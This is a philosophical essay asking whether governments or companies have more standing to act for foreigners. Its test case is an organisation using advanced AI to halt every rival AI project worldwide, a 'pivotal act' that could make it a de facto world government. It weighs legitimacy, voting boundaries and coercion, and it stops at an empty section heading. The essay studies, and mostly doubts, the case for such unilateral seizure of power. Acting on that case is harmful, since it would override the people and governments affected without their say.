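# Whether national governments have more standing than firms to act for foreigners

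## What it means to have standing to act for other people

In political decisions, standing is a claim to be the one who may decide or act for certain people. A parent has it for a small child, a lawyer for the client who hired her and, on most views, a parliament for the country that elected it. Standing doesn't depend on deciding well, so a parent who picks a bad school is still the person who gets to pick. Governments and companies often make decisions that affect people who never elected or hired them. Advanced AI makes this problem extreme, because a single organisation might use it to change the situation of nearly everyone on Earth in ways that would be hard to undo. Most of those people would be foreigners to the government that did it, or outsiders to the company that did it. It is not obvious that the government would have the better claim, or why it would, though this is a common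 view.

Suppose a company, an elected government or an authoritarian government could halt every rival advanced AI project in the world within a week, and the rivals could not prevent it. All three would have the same power and might have the same motive, a fear that some rival will build something dangerous. They differ in who put them in charge and whom they answer to. A shopkeeper in Nairobi probably did not vote for either government and does not own shares in the company.

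People who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that matches people across nearly all mental work) take such a choice seriously because the first project to build it might quickly gain an overwhelming advantage and become a de facto world government. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) sets out this possibility. They call a decisive move of this kind a "pivotal act", a term that Arbital's *Pivotal act*, a reference page for AI safety researchers, reserves for actions that make a large positive difference a billion years later. That definition requires the act to be good but doesn't specify who may perform it. The essay *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* objects on this point, arguing that humanity may well need a large change of course, but that there is reason to worry about getting all of it from a single agent.

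### Four questions about the same act

Arguments about a case like this tend to run four questions together:

1. Is the act good? Does the world go better if someone halts the rival projects than if nobody does?
2. Is the act permitted? Can anyone do it without wronging somebody, for instance by wrecking what others own?
3. Is this actor the right one to do it?
4. Must others accept it? Do the rival developers have a duty to stop, or may they resist and rebuild?

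Whether a decision is correct rarely settles whether someone has standing to make it or carry it out. *Democratic Authority* (Estlund 2007) uses the example of a jury. A properly run trial can convict an innocent man, and the jailer still has a duty not to release him. A vigilante who punishes a guilty man can still act wrongly, because he has no standing to punish him.

Philosophers use several terms to discuss the last two questions, and do not use them uniformly. Legitimacy is the moral right to exercise power over people. Authority is a right to give people directives that they have a duty to follow. In *Political Legitimacy and Democracy*, Buchanan (2002) argues that the two should be distinguished. A government can be justified in enforcing a law against theft, and its citizens can have good reasons to comply (they fear prison, or they think theft is wrong), without owing obedience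 to the government itself. An actor might therefore be entitled to halt the rival projects even if the developers would not wrong it by refusing its orders.

### Good results without standing

A stranger has no right to guess the password to a traveller's savings account and move her money from a poor fund to a better one, even if he keeps nothing for himself. If she comes home ten per cent richer, she may be grateful, but if she complains, he cannot justify what he did by citing the gain. She may change the password and reverse his trades, including the profitable ones. His success also gives him no right to manage her money next year.

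Skill alone does not give someone standing to act for other people. *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (McBride 2011) describes the philosopher Stephen Darwall's example of a financial expert whose orders about retirement savings a client would do well to follow. She knows more than he does, and he would be better off treating her word as final, but she still has no authority over him. Darwall meant the example as an objection to Joseph Raz, who holds that the normal way to establish someone's authority is to show that people comply better with the reasons they already have by following that person's directives than by working things out for themselves. Raz agreed that the expert lacks authority, but he explained this by saying that once she has named the right fund, her client knows as much about the matter as she does, so an order would add nothing to her advice.

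Estlund calls inferring a right to rule from knowledge the "expert/boss fallacy", and objects, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he allows that this question sometimes has a satisfactory answer. Consent is one such answer. For example, a doctor's right to perform a procedure comes mainly from the patient's consent and only secondarily from the doctor's skill.

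In his reply, Raz allows that expertise counts towards authority when it is combined with something else, such as a need for coordination. Peter (2019), in *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise*, builds on this point. Drivers need someone to settle which side of the road to use, and advice will not settle it. A race between AI projects may be more like traffic than like a pension, since each developer might be willing to stop if the others did. An actor who could get them all to stop might then have a claim to authority that the financial expert lacks. But the need for coordination is only a reason to have some coordinator, and a company could do this as well as a government if the others would follow it. Peter also argues that political decisions are often so complex that people can validly contest anyone's claim to expertise, and that those who decide must then be accountable to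 the people affected in some other way. Judging how dangerous a rival's AI project is seems to be open to the same kind of dispute.

### Justifying an institution and having a right over someone

*Justification and Legitimacy* (Simmons 1999) makes the point in general form by distinguishing a state's justification from its legitimacy. On Simmons's account, justifying a type of state means showing, against the anarchist, that a state of that type is morally acceptable and that people have reason to prefer it to any feasible life without a state. Legitimacy is a state's exclusive right to impose duties on particular people, to have them comply and to coerce them if they do not, which is a stronger definition than Buchanan's. A state's general merits can justify it, but its legitimacy towards a given person depends on its dealings with that person, above all on whether that person freely consented.

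Simmons himself compares states with businesses. An insurance company may be efficient, charitable and well priced, but that does not give it the right to enrol people and bill them without their consent. States do a great deal that businesses cannot, such as suppressing violence and enforcing rights, but Simmons argues that they too have no right to make unwilling people take part simply because it is useful. A state can also produce loyalty by indoctrination, so its subjects' belief that it has a right to rule, which surveys measure under the name of legitimacy, cannot be what gives it that right.

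Simmons's view is awkward for governments in the test case, because a government may have a long history with its own citizens and none with the shopkeeper in Nairobi. The company might have had more to do with her if she is a customer who accepted its terms, but buying a subscription does not amount to agreeing that the seller may decide what the rest of the world can build. On this view, neither the government nor the company starts with a right over her.

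His standard is so demanding that he believes no existing state is legitimate with respect to even a majority of its own subjects. That could be a reason to give up on consent, as Buchanan does. In Buchanan's theory, a holder of political power is legitimate if it does a credible job of protecting the basic human rights of everyone over whom it holds power, respects those rights in the process, and did not gain its position by wrongly deposing a legitimate predecessor. He bases this on a duty he thinks every person has to help ensure that all people have access to institutions that protect their rights. Nobody has a right against being made to do what that duty requires, so power can be legitimate without the consent of those subject to it.

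On Buchanan's account, foreigners' consent would be unnecessary too, but his bar on usurpers raises a problem for an actor that shuts laboratories in forty countries. It takes a decision away from forty governments, some of them legitimate. It does not depose them, so it may not be a usurper in Buchanan's sense, but it does take over some of their authority. He adds that where democratic authorisation is possible, only a democratic government can be legitimate, which counts against the company and the authoritarian government. It is harder to say who would have to authorise a decision about the whole world, because who may vote has to be settled before any vote is held.

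Kant's argument for the state is another way to justify authority over people who have not consented to it. He argues that people who live side by side without common laws threaten one another, and that each therefore has a duty to enter a civil society and accept its rules. Someone could argue likewise that developers who build dangerous systems side by side have a duty to submit to a halt. Simmons replies to Kant that a secure society can tolerate a few people who decline to join, so long as they respect the rights of the rest. That reply seems weaker for AI, because if the fears are right, one project that opts out could be enough to do the damage. Simmons himself also accepts that people must join an institution when that is the only way to fulfil some other duty. But he has another reply that still applies to AI, which is that a duty to enter some civil society does not determine which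 state anyone must obey. Even if every developer must accept a halt from somebody, it does not follow that they must accept it from the first company or government able to impose one.

### Helping people, representing them and ruling them

"Acting for humanity" can mean benefiting people, acting in their name or ruling them. Private law has long had to separate these. Roman law had rules for *negotiorum gestio*, the management of another person's affairs without a mandate. A standard case is the neighbour who repairs an absent owner's dilapidated house. Jansen (2012), in *Management of Another's Affairs without a Mandate (Negotiorum Gestio)*, traces the later development of these rules. The neighbour must render account, hand over anything he gained and pay damages if he managed badly. In most European systems he has these duties whether or not he was right to step in, but his claim for expenses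 depends on whether he was. Whether he can also sign a contract with a builder in the owner's name is a separate question and still controversial. None of these rules lets him give the owner orders. The common law has no general doctrine of this kind, and Austrian law starts from the principle that intervening in someone else's affairs is normally unlawful.

An actor that halts the rival projects in order to protect people everywhere is trying to benefit them. It would be acting in their name if what it did counted as their own act, such as promising on humanity's behalf that nobody would start again. It rules the developers, because it imposes a prohibition on them and enforces it. The same halt can be an unrequested benefit to a farmer in Bolivia and a command to a laboratory in Seoul, and the actor needs a stronger claim to command the laboratory than to benefit the farmer. The length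 of the halt also matters, because political power, as Buchanan defines it, involves an attempt to monopolise the making and enforcing of rules within a jurisdiction. A single halt might fall short of that, but keeping every laboratory shut for ten years would come much closer.

### A better claim and a sufficient one

Standing to act for other people can be comparative, but ranking one actor above another does not show that either has enough of it. When a patient is unconscious and his doctors need a decision, his sister has a better claim to make it than his employer. If he wakes up and refuses the operation, her claim is still better than the employer's, but neither claim is strong enough to overrule him.

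Theories of the state differ on whether having more standing than anyone else is enough. Simmons reads Robert Nozick as saying that it is, because a state's special right to punish in its territory comes from holding a larger share of that right than any competitor, given to it by its consenting clients. Simmons himself thinks that states become more legitimate as they come closer to being voluntary associations, but that none has yet come close enough.

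So Forethought's claim that governments have "far more legitimacy than companies" to exercise political power could be true even if both lack the right to halt anything abroad, and it could make no difference to a foreigner. If standing depends on an actor's relation to each person separately, an elected government may have a great deal of it towards its own citizens, and so more in total than any company, but still have none towards the shopkeeper in Nairobi, just like the company. Ranking the two is still useful when one of them will act regardless, or when someone has to choose which to entrust with the capability.

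### What an emergency can excuse

Some acts require no standing. Simmons observes that anyone may restrain a would-be rapist, and that anyone in an overloaded lifeboat may push away a drowning swimmer who threatens to swamp it. In his view, even the government of the Third Reich was justified in punishing rapists, although it had no right to rule. He calls such acts justified, while others might call them excused. Either way, the situation permits anyone who is there to act. If a halt were the only way to prevent an imminent catastrophe, the company could appeal to the emergency on the same terms as either government. But the appeal would not give it authority, because an emergency can permit someone to act without obliging others to comply, and few people would say that the swimmer has a duty to let go of the boat.

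The permission is also narrow. Jansen notes that nobody needs to tolerate an intervention in his affairs that is useful but not strictly necessary. An actor that has a week to respond could spend part of it showing its evidence to others, and if someone with a better claim was ready to act, its own intervention was not necessary. Comparative standing therefore matters even in a crisis. Peter describes a flight attendant who directs the evacuation of an aircraft. If he panics and shouts random instructions that happen to work, he has no legitimate authority, even though the passengers obey him, because he does not know what he is doing. A company or government that halted the world's AI projects on a hunch would also lack legitimate authority, even if the hunch were right. An attendant who does have authority over the passengers presumably loses it once they are safely in the terminal.

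The hardest condition to meet may be that an emergency exists. People in a lifeboat can see the water coming in, but there would be no such clear evidence that a rival's project is weeks away from disaster. The actor that declares the emergency would also end up with the only advanced AI project still running.

### Grounds for a better claim

Since an emergency does not favour governments as such, the case for their standing has to rest on something that companies lack or have less of. Votes are the obvious candidate, although foreigners do not cast them. Coercion may have to be justified to everyone coerced, and a state may have authority beyond its citizens. Officials have duties to the public, whereas managers have duties to shareholders. States are responsible under international law for certain wrongs, and injured people can sometimes sue in court, though not always against the same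 defendants. An actor might also claim the right to decide because it benefits the whole world, because it represents a very large number of people (a coalition of states could represent more than any one of them), or because the public trusts it. For each of these grounds, it matters whether it extends to foreigners and whether a company could have it too.

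## Who should have a vote when a decision affects everyone

An election gives a government a claim to act for the people who could vote in it. Whether it also gives the government a claim to act for a shopkeeper in Nairobi depends on whether she should have had a vote too. Democratic theorists call the people entitled to take part in a decision the demos, and the question of who belongs to it the boundary problem.

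A group cannot vote on its own membership without first knowing who may take part in that vote, and a vote on that would need an electorate of its own. The political theorist Frederick Whelan set out this problem in 1983. *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* (Arrhenius 2018) illustrates it with Northern Ireland, a case Whelan also discusses. An old-style unionist might want a referendum in the whole United Kingdom, or perhaps only in Northern Ireland. An Irish nationalist would regard both electorates as gerrymandered. Both can be committed democrats, but another referendum would not settle their dispute, because they would disagree about who should vote in it. Whelan concluded that democracy is a method by which an existing group governs itself, so it cannot determine who belongs to the group. He thought that admitting this might lead people to moderate their claims that democracy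 is the only source of legitimate government.

Giving everyone a vote on whether to halt the world's rival AI projects seems natural, but it needs a principle to justify it, and some principles for deciding who gets a vote would not include everyone.

### Affected people, subjected people and nations

On the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. On the all-subjected principle, everyone whom the decision binds or coerces should have a say. A third view gives a say to people who share a nationality, society or culture. In *Who Should Decide?*, Valentini (2024) discusses all three and notes that the nationality view has the fewest supporters.

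The all-affected principle gives the most people a say in the test case. A halt might save the shopkeeper's life if the fears about AI are right, and it might deprive her of cheaper medicines if they are wrong. So she has a claim to a say, as does almost everyone else.

The all-subjected principle has a longer history in the struggle for the vote. During the French Revolution, Olympe de Gouges argued that if women could go to the scaffold, they should also be able to enter the legislature. In the test case, the developers who have to stop work are the most clearly subjected. Nobody orders the shopkeeper to do anything, but Arrhenius points out that he is subject to Sweden's seat belt law even if he never travels by car, because he would be liable to prosecution if he rode without one. In that sense, a worldwide ban on advanced AI would bind the shopkeeper too.

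Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, rejects this kind of extension. He thinks subjection supports a claim to vote only when it shapes a person's life by opening some options and closing others. That would mostly limit the vote to the developers and those who depend on them. Arash Abizadeh, by contrast, holds that the demos in principle has no boundaries. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, suggest treating the all-subjected principle as part of the all-affected principle, which would include the shopkeeper again.

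Neither reading distinguishes much between the government and the company. A government that bans foreign projects by law subjects people to its rules as a company cannot, but this only strengthens the case for giving those people a vote. If the government sabotages the laboratories' computers instead, it issues no law, and its relation to the developers is much like that of a company doing the same.

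The nationality view is less demanding, but it also gives the acting government less support. Voters in the acting country share a nationality with one another but not with the shopkeeper, so their votes support a claim to govern at home but not in Kenya. Valentini doubts that shared nationality is in itself a reason to give someone a vote. She thinks it matters because democracies work better where people trust and understand one another.

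### How the electorate grows to include the world

Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the all-affected principle, followed consistently, leads to a worldwide electorate for almost every decision. In *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (2015), Lagerspetz reconstructs the argument and accepts that this reading of the principle is the only coherent one.

A rule that only people whom a decision actually affects may vote on it is circular. Suppose a government can dam one of two rivers, and each dam would flood a different village. Under this rule, only the flooded village was entitled to vote. But nobody can know which village that is until the vote is over, and the choice of voters may determine the result.

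Goodin avoids the circularity by including everyone the decision could possibly affect. Both villages then get a vote, which seems right. But the government could also have spent the money on a hospital, or sent it abroad, so people who would have gained from those uses have an interest too. The same applies to decisions about what to put on the agenda. Goodin accepts that, ideally, almost everyone alive would have a vote on almost every decision, wherever it is made. He admits this is impractical and recommends looking for the feasible arrangement that comes closest.

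Critics have taken this as a sign that the principle includes too many people. Arrhenius thinks Goodin did not need to move from actual to possible effects. He counts someone as affected if she does better under one of the available options than under another. Suppose one policy gives group X a benefit of 10 and group Y a loss of 10, while the alternative gives X a benefit of 5 and leaves Y at zero. Y has 10 at stake whichever policy wins, so we can know before the vote that Y should take part. People who would have a stake only in some other choice can be left out. *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (Owen 2012) also defends limiting the principle to people who are actually affected.

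Whelan also objected that someone must decide who is affected, apparently by another vote. Arrhenius replies that this is a question about evidence, and no more a matter for a vote than what makes people's lives go well. That seems right in theory, but in practice the actor planning a halt would probably judge the evidence itself.

Arrhenius's version keeps most electorates small, so the school board of Waco, Texas, can set its curriculum without consulting voters in Iceland. A worldwide halt is unusual because even this narrower test includes nearly everyone, so the case for consulting the world does not depend on Goodin's more extreme conclusion.

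### The equally unelected argument

These principles suggest an argument against giving elected governments any special standing abroad:

1. Everyone whose important interests a decision affects has a claim to a say in it.
2. A worldwide halt to rival AI projects would affect the important interests of nearly everyone.
3. An election gives a say in what a government does only to that country's citizens.
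4. So towards foreigners, an elected government is as unelected as a company.

Foreigners do not elect a country's government or a firm's leaders. If people should have a say in decisions that affect their interests, foreigners can complain that governments and firms both denied them a say they should have had. They can make the same complaint about an authoritarian government, and so can its own citizens.

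Foreigners mostly have no vote in another country's elections, though some countries let resident foreigners vote in local ones. Foreigners anywhere can also lobby. When Sweden chose a site for its Barsebäck nuclear plant across the water from Copenhagen, the Danes had no vote, but Arrhenius concedes that they could use Swedish free speech to argue their case. Outsiders can lobby companies too, and a company's customers can also take their business elsewhere. That gives customers real power in an ordinary market but little here, because a customer who cancels her subscription would still have to live with the halt.

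A halt would also almost certainly affect nearly everyone. Lagerspetz holds that only harms can create a right to take part. People whom the halt would save can still qualify, because letting the race continue would harm them. A farmer in Bolivia who has never used a computer is in this position. But he may have less at stake than a developer in Seoul, which raises the question of whether their votes should count equally.

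### Votes in proportion to stakes

Equal votes can treat people unfairly when their stakes differ. Lagerspetz imagines a decision that affects a thousand people, but on which a million others with nothing at stake may also vote. Goodin thinks this would be harmless, because votes cast without an interest would tend to cancel out. Lagerspetz replies that people also vote from prejudice or because they dislike how others live, so the million could outvote the thousand for those reasons.

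In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) propose that each person's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. A person's stake is how much the decision affects their interests, so feeling strongly about an issue does not increase it. Equal votes are right when stakes are roughly equal, as they plausibly are among citizens in a national election.

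They also show that weighted votes can lead to good results. Let *I*(x) stand for how well a person's interests fare under option x. The function *f* converts this into a score, and it can give extra weight to improvements for people who are badly off. In a choice between x and y, each person's vote has the weight

|*f*(*I*(x)) − *f*(*I*(y))|,

which is the size of the difference that the choice makes to her score. If everyone votes for the option that is better for her, the votes for x add up to the total gains from choosing it, and the votes against add up to the total losses. So x wins exactly when it has the higher total score. The vote is still needed, because the weights record how much each person has at stake but not which option she prefers.

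The weights have to be worked out separately for each pair of options, because someone might have a lot at stake in whether a halt happens but very little in whether it lasts nine years or ten.

To see what this would mean for an elected government, imagine a world of 100 people, 4 of whom are citizens of the acting country. If each citizen has *k* times as much at stake as each outsider, the citizens' fair share of the say is

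4*k* / (4*k* + 96).

With equal stakes, the citizens' share of the say is 4%. If each citizen has twice an outsider's stake, it rises only to 8/104, or about 7.7%. It reaches half when *k* is 24, meaning that the halt matters 24 times as much to each citizen as to each outsider. Such a large difference is hard to believe if the danger is that everyone will die. It might be easier to believe if the stakes are money or power, since the acting country could gain a great deal from having the only advanced AI project left, but outsiders would then have more to lose as well.

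Brighouse and Fleurbaey observe that every election so far has used unequal weights, mostly by giving equal votes to the members of a restricted group and a weight of zero to everyone else. Shareholders' meetings, another of their examples, weight votes by shares. A foreigner who owns no shares therefore has a weight of zero in both a national election and a shareholders' meeting. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think the principle that power should be proportional to people's stakes "cries out for" some kind of world government, because so many issues now have worldwide consequences.

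### Whether being affected earns a vote

The most doubtful step in the "equally unelected" argument is the claim that people whose interests are at stake should have a say. Robert Nozick imagined a woman with four suitors. Her choice of husband matters a great deal to all four, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on it. Arrhenius answers that having a say need not mean having a vote. The suitors may plead their case, but she keeps a veto because her interest in whom she marries is so basic.

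Job applicants are a harder case for the principle. They often have more at stake in an appointment than anyone on the selection committee, but letting them join it would be absurd. Miller concludes that people whose interests are at stake can usually demand only that the decision-makers give those interests due consideration. Sometimes they should also have a chance to present their views and, more rarely, to take part in the decision. Compensation may be enough for some losses. A company that has to close a laboratory might have a claim to compensation but not to a vote on the closure, although money could hardly make up for a mistake that kills people.

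Valentini distinguishes who should make a decision from how they should make it, and argues that the decision's effect on someone more often bears on how it should be made. She gives the example of two votes in 2016 that excluded her as an Italian living in Britain, the Brexit referendum and the American presidential election. The election probably affected her more, yet she found her exclusion from the referendum more troubling, for two reasons. Britain could easily have let long-term residents from the European Union vote, and many of them had moved there on terms that the referendum threatened to change. But letting the whole world vote for the American president would be unworkable in a world of separate states, so she thinks the United States cannot have wronged her by leaving her out.

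Her reasoning partly excuses an actor that has a week to respond to a danger, since nobody can organise a world vote in a week. It excuses less when an actor has spent years acquiring the power to halt everyone else's projects, because that actor had time to find out what people abroad wanted, even if a full vote was never possible. Lagerspetz's weaker version of the all-affected principle fits this situation well. He thinks that being significantly affected usually gives someone a right to be heard, for instance through consultation, a complaint or an appeal, but not to an equal vote.

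If these objections succeed, they weaken the complaint that foreigners had no vote equally against the company and the government. It would then matter which was more likely to give foreigners' interests due consideration. Elections are weak evidence that the government would, because they give officials a reason to care about voters but no similar reason to care about anyone else.

### Changing the decision instead of the electorate

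Miller objects to treating the boundary problem as a question about voters alone. He distinguishes three things that have to fit together: the domain (where and to whom a decision applies), the constituency (who takes part in making it), and the scope (the range of issues a body may decide). Oxford City Council, for example, decides on rubbish collection within the city but not on health services. When the three don't fit, changing any one of them may help.

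An elected government that orders a worldwide halt imposes it on people who had no vote in electing that government, and the halt covers projects that other countries would normally regulate. One remedy would be to give the world a vote, but the government could also limit the halt to laboratories on its own territory or leave the decision to an international body. Saunders (2012), in *Defining the demos*, similarly suggests limiting what a demos may do to outsiders instead of giving them votes, just as individuals may usually act as they like so long as they do not injure others.

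Miller applies this reasoning to criminal laws that reach beyond a state's borders. He argues that states should generally stop making such laws and rely on reciprocal agreements with other states. He makes an exception for self-defence, such as preventing an imminent terrorist attack. A government that feared a rival's AI would no doubt appeal to this exception, and a company could too.

He also has reasons to doubt that a single world vote would be very democratic. He thinks voters have equal influence mainly when a stable group makes many decisions together, so that people who lose one vote can win others. A halt that is hard to undo gives the losers no such chance. He adds that a democracy needs enough solidarity for people to accept decisions they dislike and to avoid imposing divisive ones. States can sometimes negotiate valuable international rules, even if nobody can put those rules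 under direct democratic control. This supports governments as parties to an agreement, but it gives little support to a government that acts alone.

Other theorists extend the demand for inclusion beyond states. *Boundaries of Political Communities and the All-Affected Principle* (2024) bases it on social power, the ability to change how others act through shared beliefs, and treats this power as needing democratic control wherever it occurs. Macdonald, in *The All Affected Principle and Global Political Legitimacy*, argues that who is included, and how, should vary between institutions. For AI, a fair vote on a halt would be only a small part of democratic global governance. People would still need some influence over who receives the benefits of advanced AI and who bears its burdens, which depends on institutions such as tax systems and labour law as well as on rules for the technology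 itself.

### Whether a vote by some of the affected counts

An elected government could reply that it is better for some of the people affected to have a say than for none. Suppose one in 10,000 of them owns shares in the company, while 4 in 100 are citizens of the acting country. The election includes 400 times as many of the people affected as a shareholder vote would. Arrhenius treats the all-affected principle as an ideal for comparing procedures, most of which will fall short of it. The government's procedure seems to come closer to that ideal than the company's.

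But the citizens in this example receive all of the say, which is 25 times the 4% that equal stakes would give them. The shareholders receive 10,000 times their share, so the government still comes closer by this measure. Lagerspetz questions whether being closer in this way makes an arrangement better. He argues that if it is impossible for everyone to vote, a vote by the members of one state is not necessarily the next best thing, because the reasons against a vote by everyone may also count against a vote by them.

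Giving only some of the affected people a vote can also make things worse for the rest. Arrhenius imagines that the American government plans a nuclear test and holds a referendum on where to carry it out. In Nevada the fallout would kill and injure Americans, and at the border it would affect only Mexicans. Most Americans vote for the border. The fallout then harms Mexicans, who had no vote, because the government let its own citizens decide. A company without voters might have chosen either site, perhaps whichever was cheaper.

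The value of a partial vote therefore seems to depend on whether voters and outsiders want the same thing. If a rival's project threatened to kill everyone, the citizens of the acting country would have good reason to support a halt, which would also protect the shopkeeper in Nairobi. Their interests are much less likely to match hers once the halt is in place and their own country has the only advanced AI project still running. The citizens may also have had little say in the halt itself. If the government acts within a week, they will have voted only for the people who made the decision, perhaps years earlier and because of other issues.

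## Whether coercing foreigners must be justified to them

Foreigners may have a stronger complaint against a government that coerces them than against one whose decisions merely affect them. Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, uses this idea to argue that a democracy has no right to close its borders without giving foreigners a part in the decision. The all-affected principle would have made his case easier, but he relies on a narrower premise about coercion:

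1. A state must democratically justify its coercive power to everyone over whom it exercises that power.
2. A state's border controls subject foreigners, as well as citizens, to its coercive power.
3. So a state must democratically justify its border controls to foreigners too.

On what he calls the liberal standard, a law is acceptable if the state could justify it to each person as someone free and equal, so even an enlightened autocrat's laws might pass. Democratic justification also requires that the people subject to a law have a real chance to take part, as equals, in the process that produces it. He wants to show committed democrats what their own principles imply, not to defend democracy itself.

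### Why a border might coerce someone who never crosses it

The first premise rests on the value of personal autonomy. Following Joseph Raz, Abizadeh says that an autonomous person needs the mental capacity to form plans, an adequate range of valuable options, and independence from the will of others. He thinks coercion always invades her independence, even when a law closes only one option and leaves her with her mental capacities and plenty of other things to do. Similarly, a slave with a generous master and a pleasant life still lives under the master's will. States may still coerce people, for instance because their lives would be less autonomous without laws, but they have to justify it.

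A democrat might accept this but take "everyone" to mean every citizen. Abizadeh, who thinks the demos has no boundaries in principle, replies that drawing a border exercises power over the people it leaves out. A state therefore cannot refuse to justify its border to them on the grounds that they are outsiders.

For the second premise, he distinguishes being subject to coercion from being coerced. The state subjects someone to coercion if it credibly threatens to use physical force against her for doing something and intends the threat to give her a reason not to do it, even if the threat doesn't change her behaviour. American border law therefore coerces a Mexican who stays at home for fear of arrest, while a Mexican who crosses anyway and a Zambian who has never wanted to go are only subject to coercion.

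Abizadeh would accept international bodies that set entry rules jointly or delegate them to individual states, so his view does not require the whole world to vote on every country's visa rules. He would also give people a larger say if entry matters more to them. In his view, the United Nations has not already delegated this power by treating borders as each state's own business, because the people subject to border controls did not take part on equal terms.

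### Closing one option

Miller (2010), in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive*, attacks the second premise by distinguishing coercion from prevention. In his sense, coercion forces someone into a fairly specific course of action, while prevention rules out one course and leaves others open. *The Debate of Immigration* (Nguyen 2014) sets out Miller's examples. A mugger who demands a woman's cash at knifepoint coerces her. Jane, who tells Peter she will have dinner with him anywhere but a Thai restaurant, only prevents him from having Thai food with her. A man who keeps his door shut against an obnoxious neighbour also prevents rather than coerces. Prevention limits people's freedom and needs some justification, but in Miller's view it does not entitle them to a part in making the rules.

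Whether an exclusion leaves someone autonomous then depends on what else she can do. Miller (2024), in *Immigration*, imagines someone who wants to be an opera singer in a country that has many kinds of music but no opera. She cannot do what she most wants, but she has an adequate range of options, because adequacy depends on the interests people generally have, not on her own ambition. Most would-be immigrants from decent states would be in a similar position.

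Mendoza (2020), in *Crimmigration and the Ethics of Migration*, notes that Miller still counts some border enforcement as coercion, including handcuffing migrants and forcing their boats to turn round, and that he treats the difference between coercion and prevention as one of degree. Mendoza objects that the category of prevention can still include very harsh policies. In 1994 the United States adopted a strategy of making illegal entry from Mexico so difficult and dangerous that people would not try, and more than 3,200 migrants died crossing the border over roughly the next decade. Mendoza thinks Miller would have to classify this strategy as prevention because it left migrants the option of staying at home.

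### Threats that people can avoid

Abizadeh (2010), in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*, replies that most criminal law would count as prevention too. A law against murder rules out one thing and leaves people free to do almost anything else. If preventive laws needed no democratic justification, a state would not owe even its own citizens a say in many of the laws that threaten them with prison. He doubts that a committed democrat like Miller wants to accept this.

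He traces the mistake to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that a known and general law doesn't coerce people who can avoid the penalty. But someone who obeys to stay out of prison avoids the penalty and not the threat, which has already changed what she does. Miller had made the same criticism of Hayek in 1989.

Abizadeh also changes the restaurant example. Suppose Jane credibly threatens to kill Peter or lock him up if he eats at the Thai restaurant. Peter can still go to every other restaurant in town, so on Miller's definition she has not coerced him, which is hard to believe. The threat of force against his body makes this coercion, and border laws contain such a threat.

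This seems to meet Miller's objection for threats of force. It does less to show that foreigners are subject to the threat, or that everyone subject to it should get a vote. James, in *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders*, agrees that preventive laws coerce but disputes both points. He cycles past a maximum security prison in his town that would search him if he visited. He doesn't think the prison coerces him as he rides by, and he thinks most foreigners stand in the same relation to another country's border. He would also narrow the first premise, so that a state owes democratic justification only to people who are involuntarily and indefinitely subject to its coercion.

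### Coercion in a worldwide halt

The cyclist is a poor comparison for a developer in Seoul whose project a foreign power wants to stop, because she would be threatened at work in her own country, without approaching anyone's border. A closer precedent is the Helms-Burton Act of 1996, in which the United States threatened foreign companies that trade with Cuba. Abizadeh mentions it as one of the rare laws that, like border laws, address outsiders and so need to be justified to them. James's narrower premise would probably also include the developer if the halt had no end date, but might not if it lasted a week.

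Whether a halt is coercion also depends on how the actor carries it out. For both Abizadeh and Miller, soldiers who occupy a laboratory coerce the people in it. So does anyone who threatens the developers with force unless they hand over their models or admit inspectors, because the threat is meant to make them take specific actions. An order that only tells developers to stop, backed by a threat, is coercion for Abizadeh but less clearly so for Miller, because an engineer who may not train an advanced AI can do other work. Miller might call the order prevention until somebody enforced it. But he accepts that prevention requires democratic justification when it leaves people without an adequate range of options, which could be true of someone whose whole career is in this field.

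Sabotage is harder to classify. An actor that wipes a laboratory's computers from another continent does not threaten anyone or use physical force against them. Abizadeh counts physical force against a person as coercion, but he leaves open whether taking away people's options in other ways also counts. It would be strange if sabotage without warning needed less justification than a threat, since it takes away the same option and also denies the developers the chance to comply, object or negotiate. If sabotage is not coercion, that seems a reason to think that actors must justify more than coercion to outsiders.

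The coercion argument also distributes claims oddly. It gives the developers the clearest claim to a say in the decision, although they may be the people creating the danger. The shopkeeper in Nairobi has a weaker claim. A worldwide ban would threaten her too, at least formally, but Abizadeh's approach would give her only a small say because she has no use for the forbidden option. If the actor used sabotage instead of a ban, she might have no claim on this ground, even if the decision determined whether she lived, and would have to appeal to the all-affected principle instead.

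An actor might answer that nobody owes an attacker a vote before stopping him. Abizadeh argues in the similar case of the obnoxious neighbour that the householder need not democratically justify pushing him out of the door, but the law that allows householders to use force should come from a process in which the neighbour could take part. The world's developers have not helped to make any such rule for dangerous AI projects. A halt in a real emergency might therefore satisfy the liberal standard, if the actor could give every developer good reasons for it, but fail the democratic one.

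### Whether claiming a right to coerce helps a state

Abizadeh writes about states, but his reasons also apply to private threats, and a company that halted foreign projects by force would have the same kind of power over the developers as a state. Miller gives the example of a Scottish landowner who threatens to have trespassers on his island shot. Abizadeh says that this threat invades people's independence, so democratically justified laws should regulate such threats. The company would be in the landowner's position, except that its threat would apply worldwide.

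A state, unlike the company, can act through law. Abizadeh accepts that force is legitimate only under public and general laws that officials apply impartially. Such laws would be of some use to the developer in Seoul, who could find out in advance what the state forbids and perhaps contest a decision about her own laboratory. A company could publish rules too, but it would have no legal power to enforce them on her.

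But a law cannot make up for a foreigner's lack of a vote. The state can tell its citizens that its coercion also gives them courts, police and other things that make their lives more autonomous, but it usually provides none of these to her. *A migration veil of ignorance* (2015), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, makes a related point. Its author doubts that the usual argument for a state's right to command works even for citizens, but is certain that it fails for would-be immigrants whom the state keeps out.

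Claiming a right may even leave the state with more to justify than a company. A company that sabotages its rivals could argue only that it was necessary, without claiming that they ought to obey it. A government that bans the rivals' work by law usually claims that they have a duty to comply and that it may punish them if they don't, so it has to defend its authority over them as well as its decision to stop the work. It could drop that claim and argue only necessity, but then its defence would be the same as the company's.

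Abizadeh's argument is especially awkward for an elected government, which justifies its power at home by saying that people should have a part in making the laws that coerce them. Such a government needs to explain why this principle doesn't apply to people abroad. An authoritarian government or a company can ignore the principle without contradicting itself, but that does not mean it owes foreigners less.

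### The American order of June 2026

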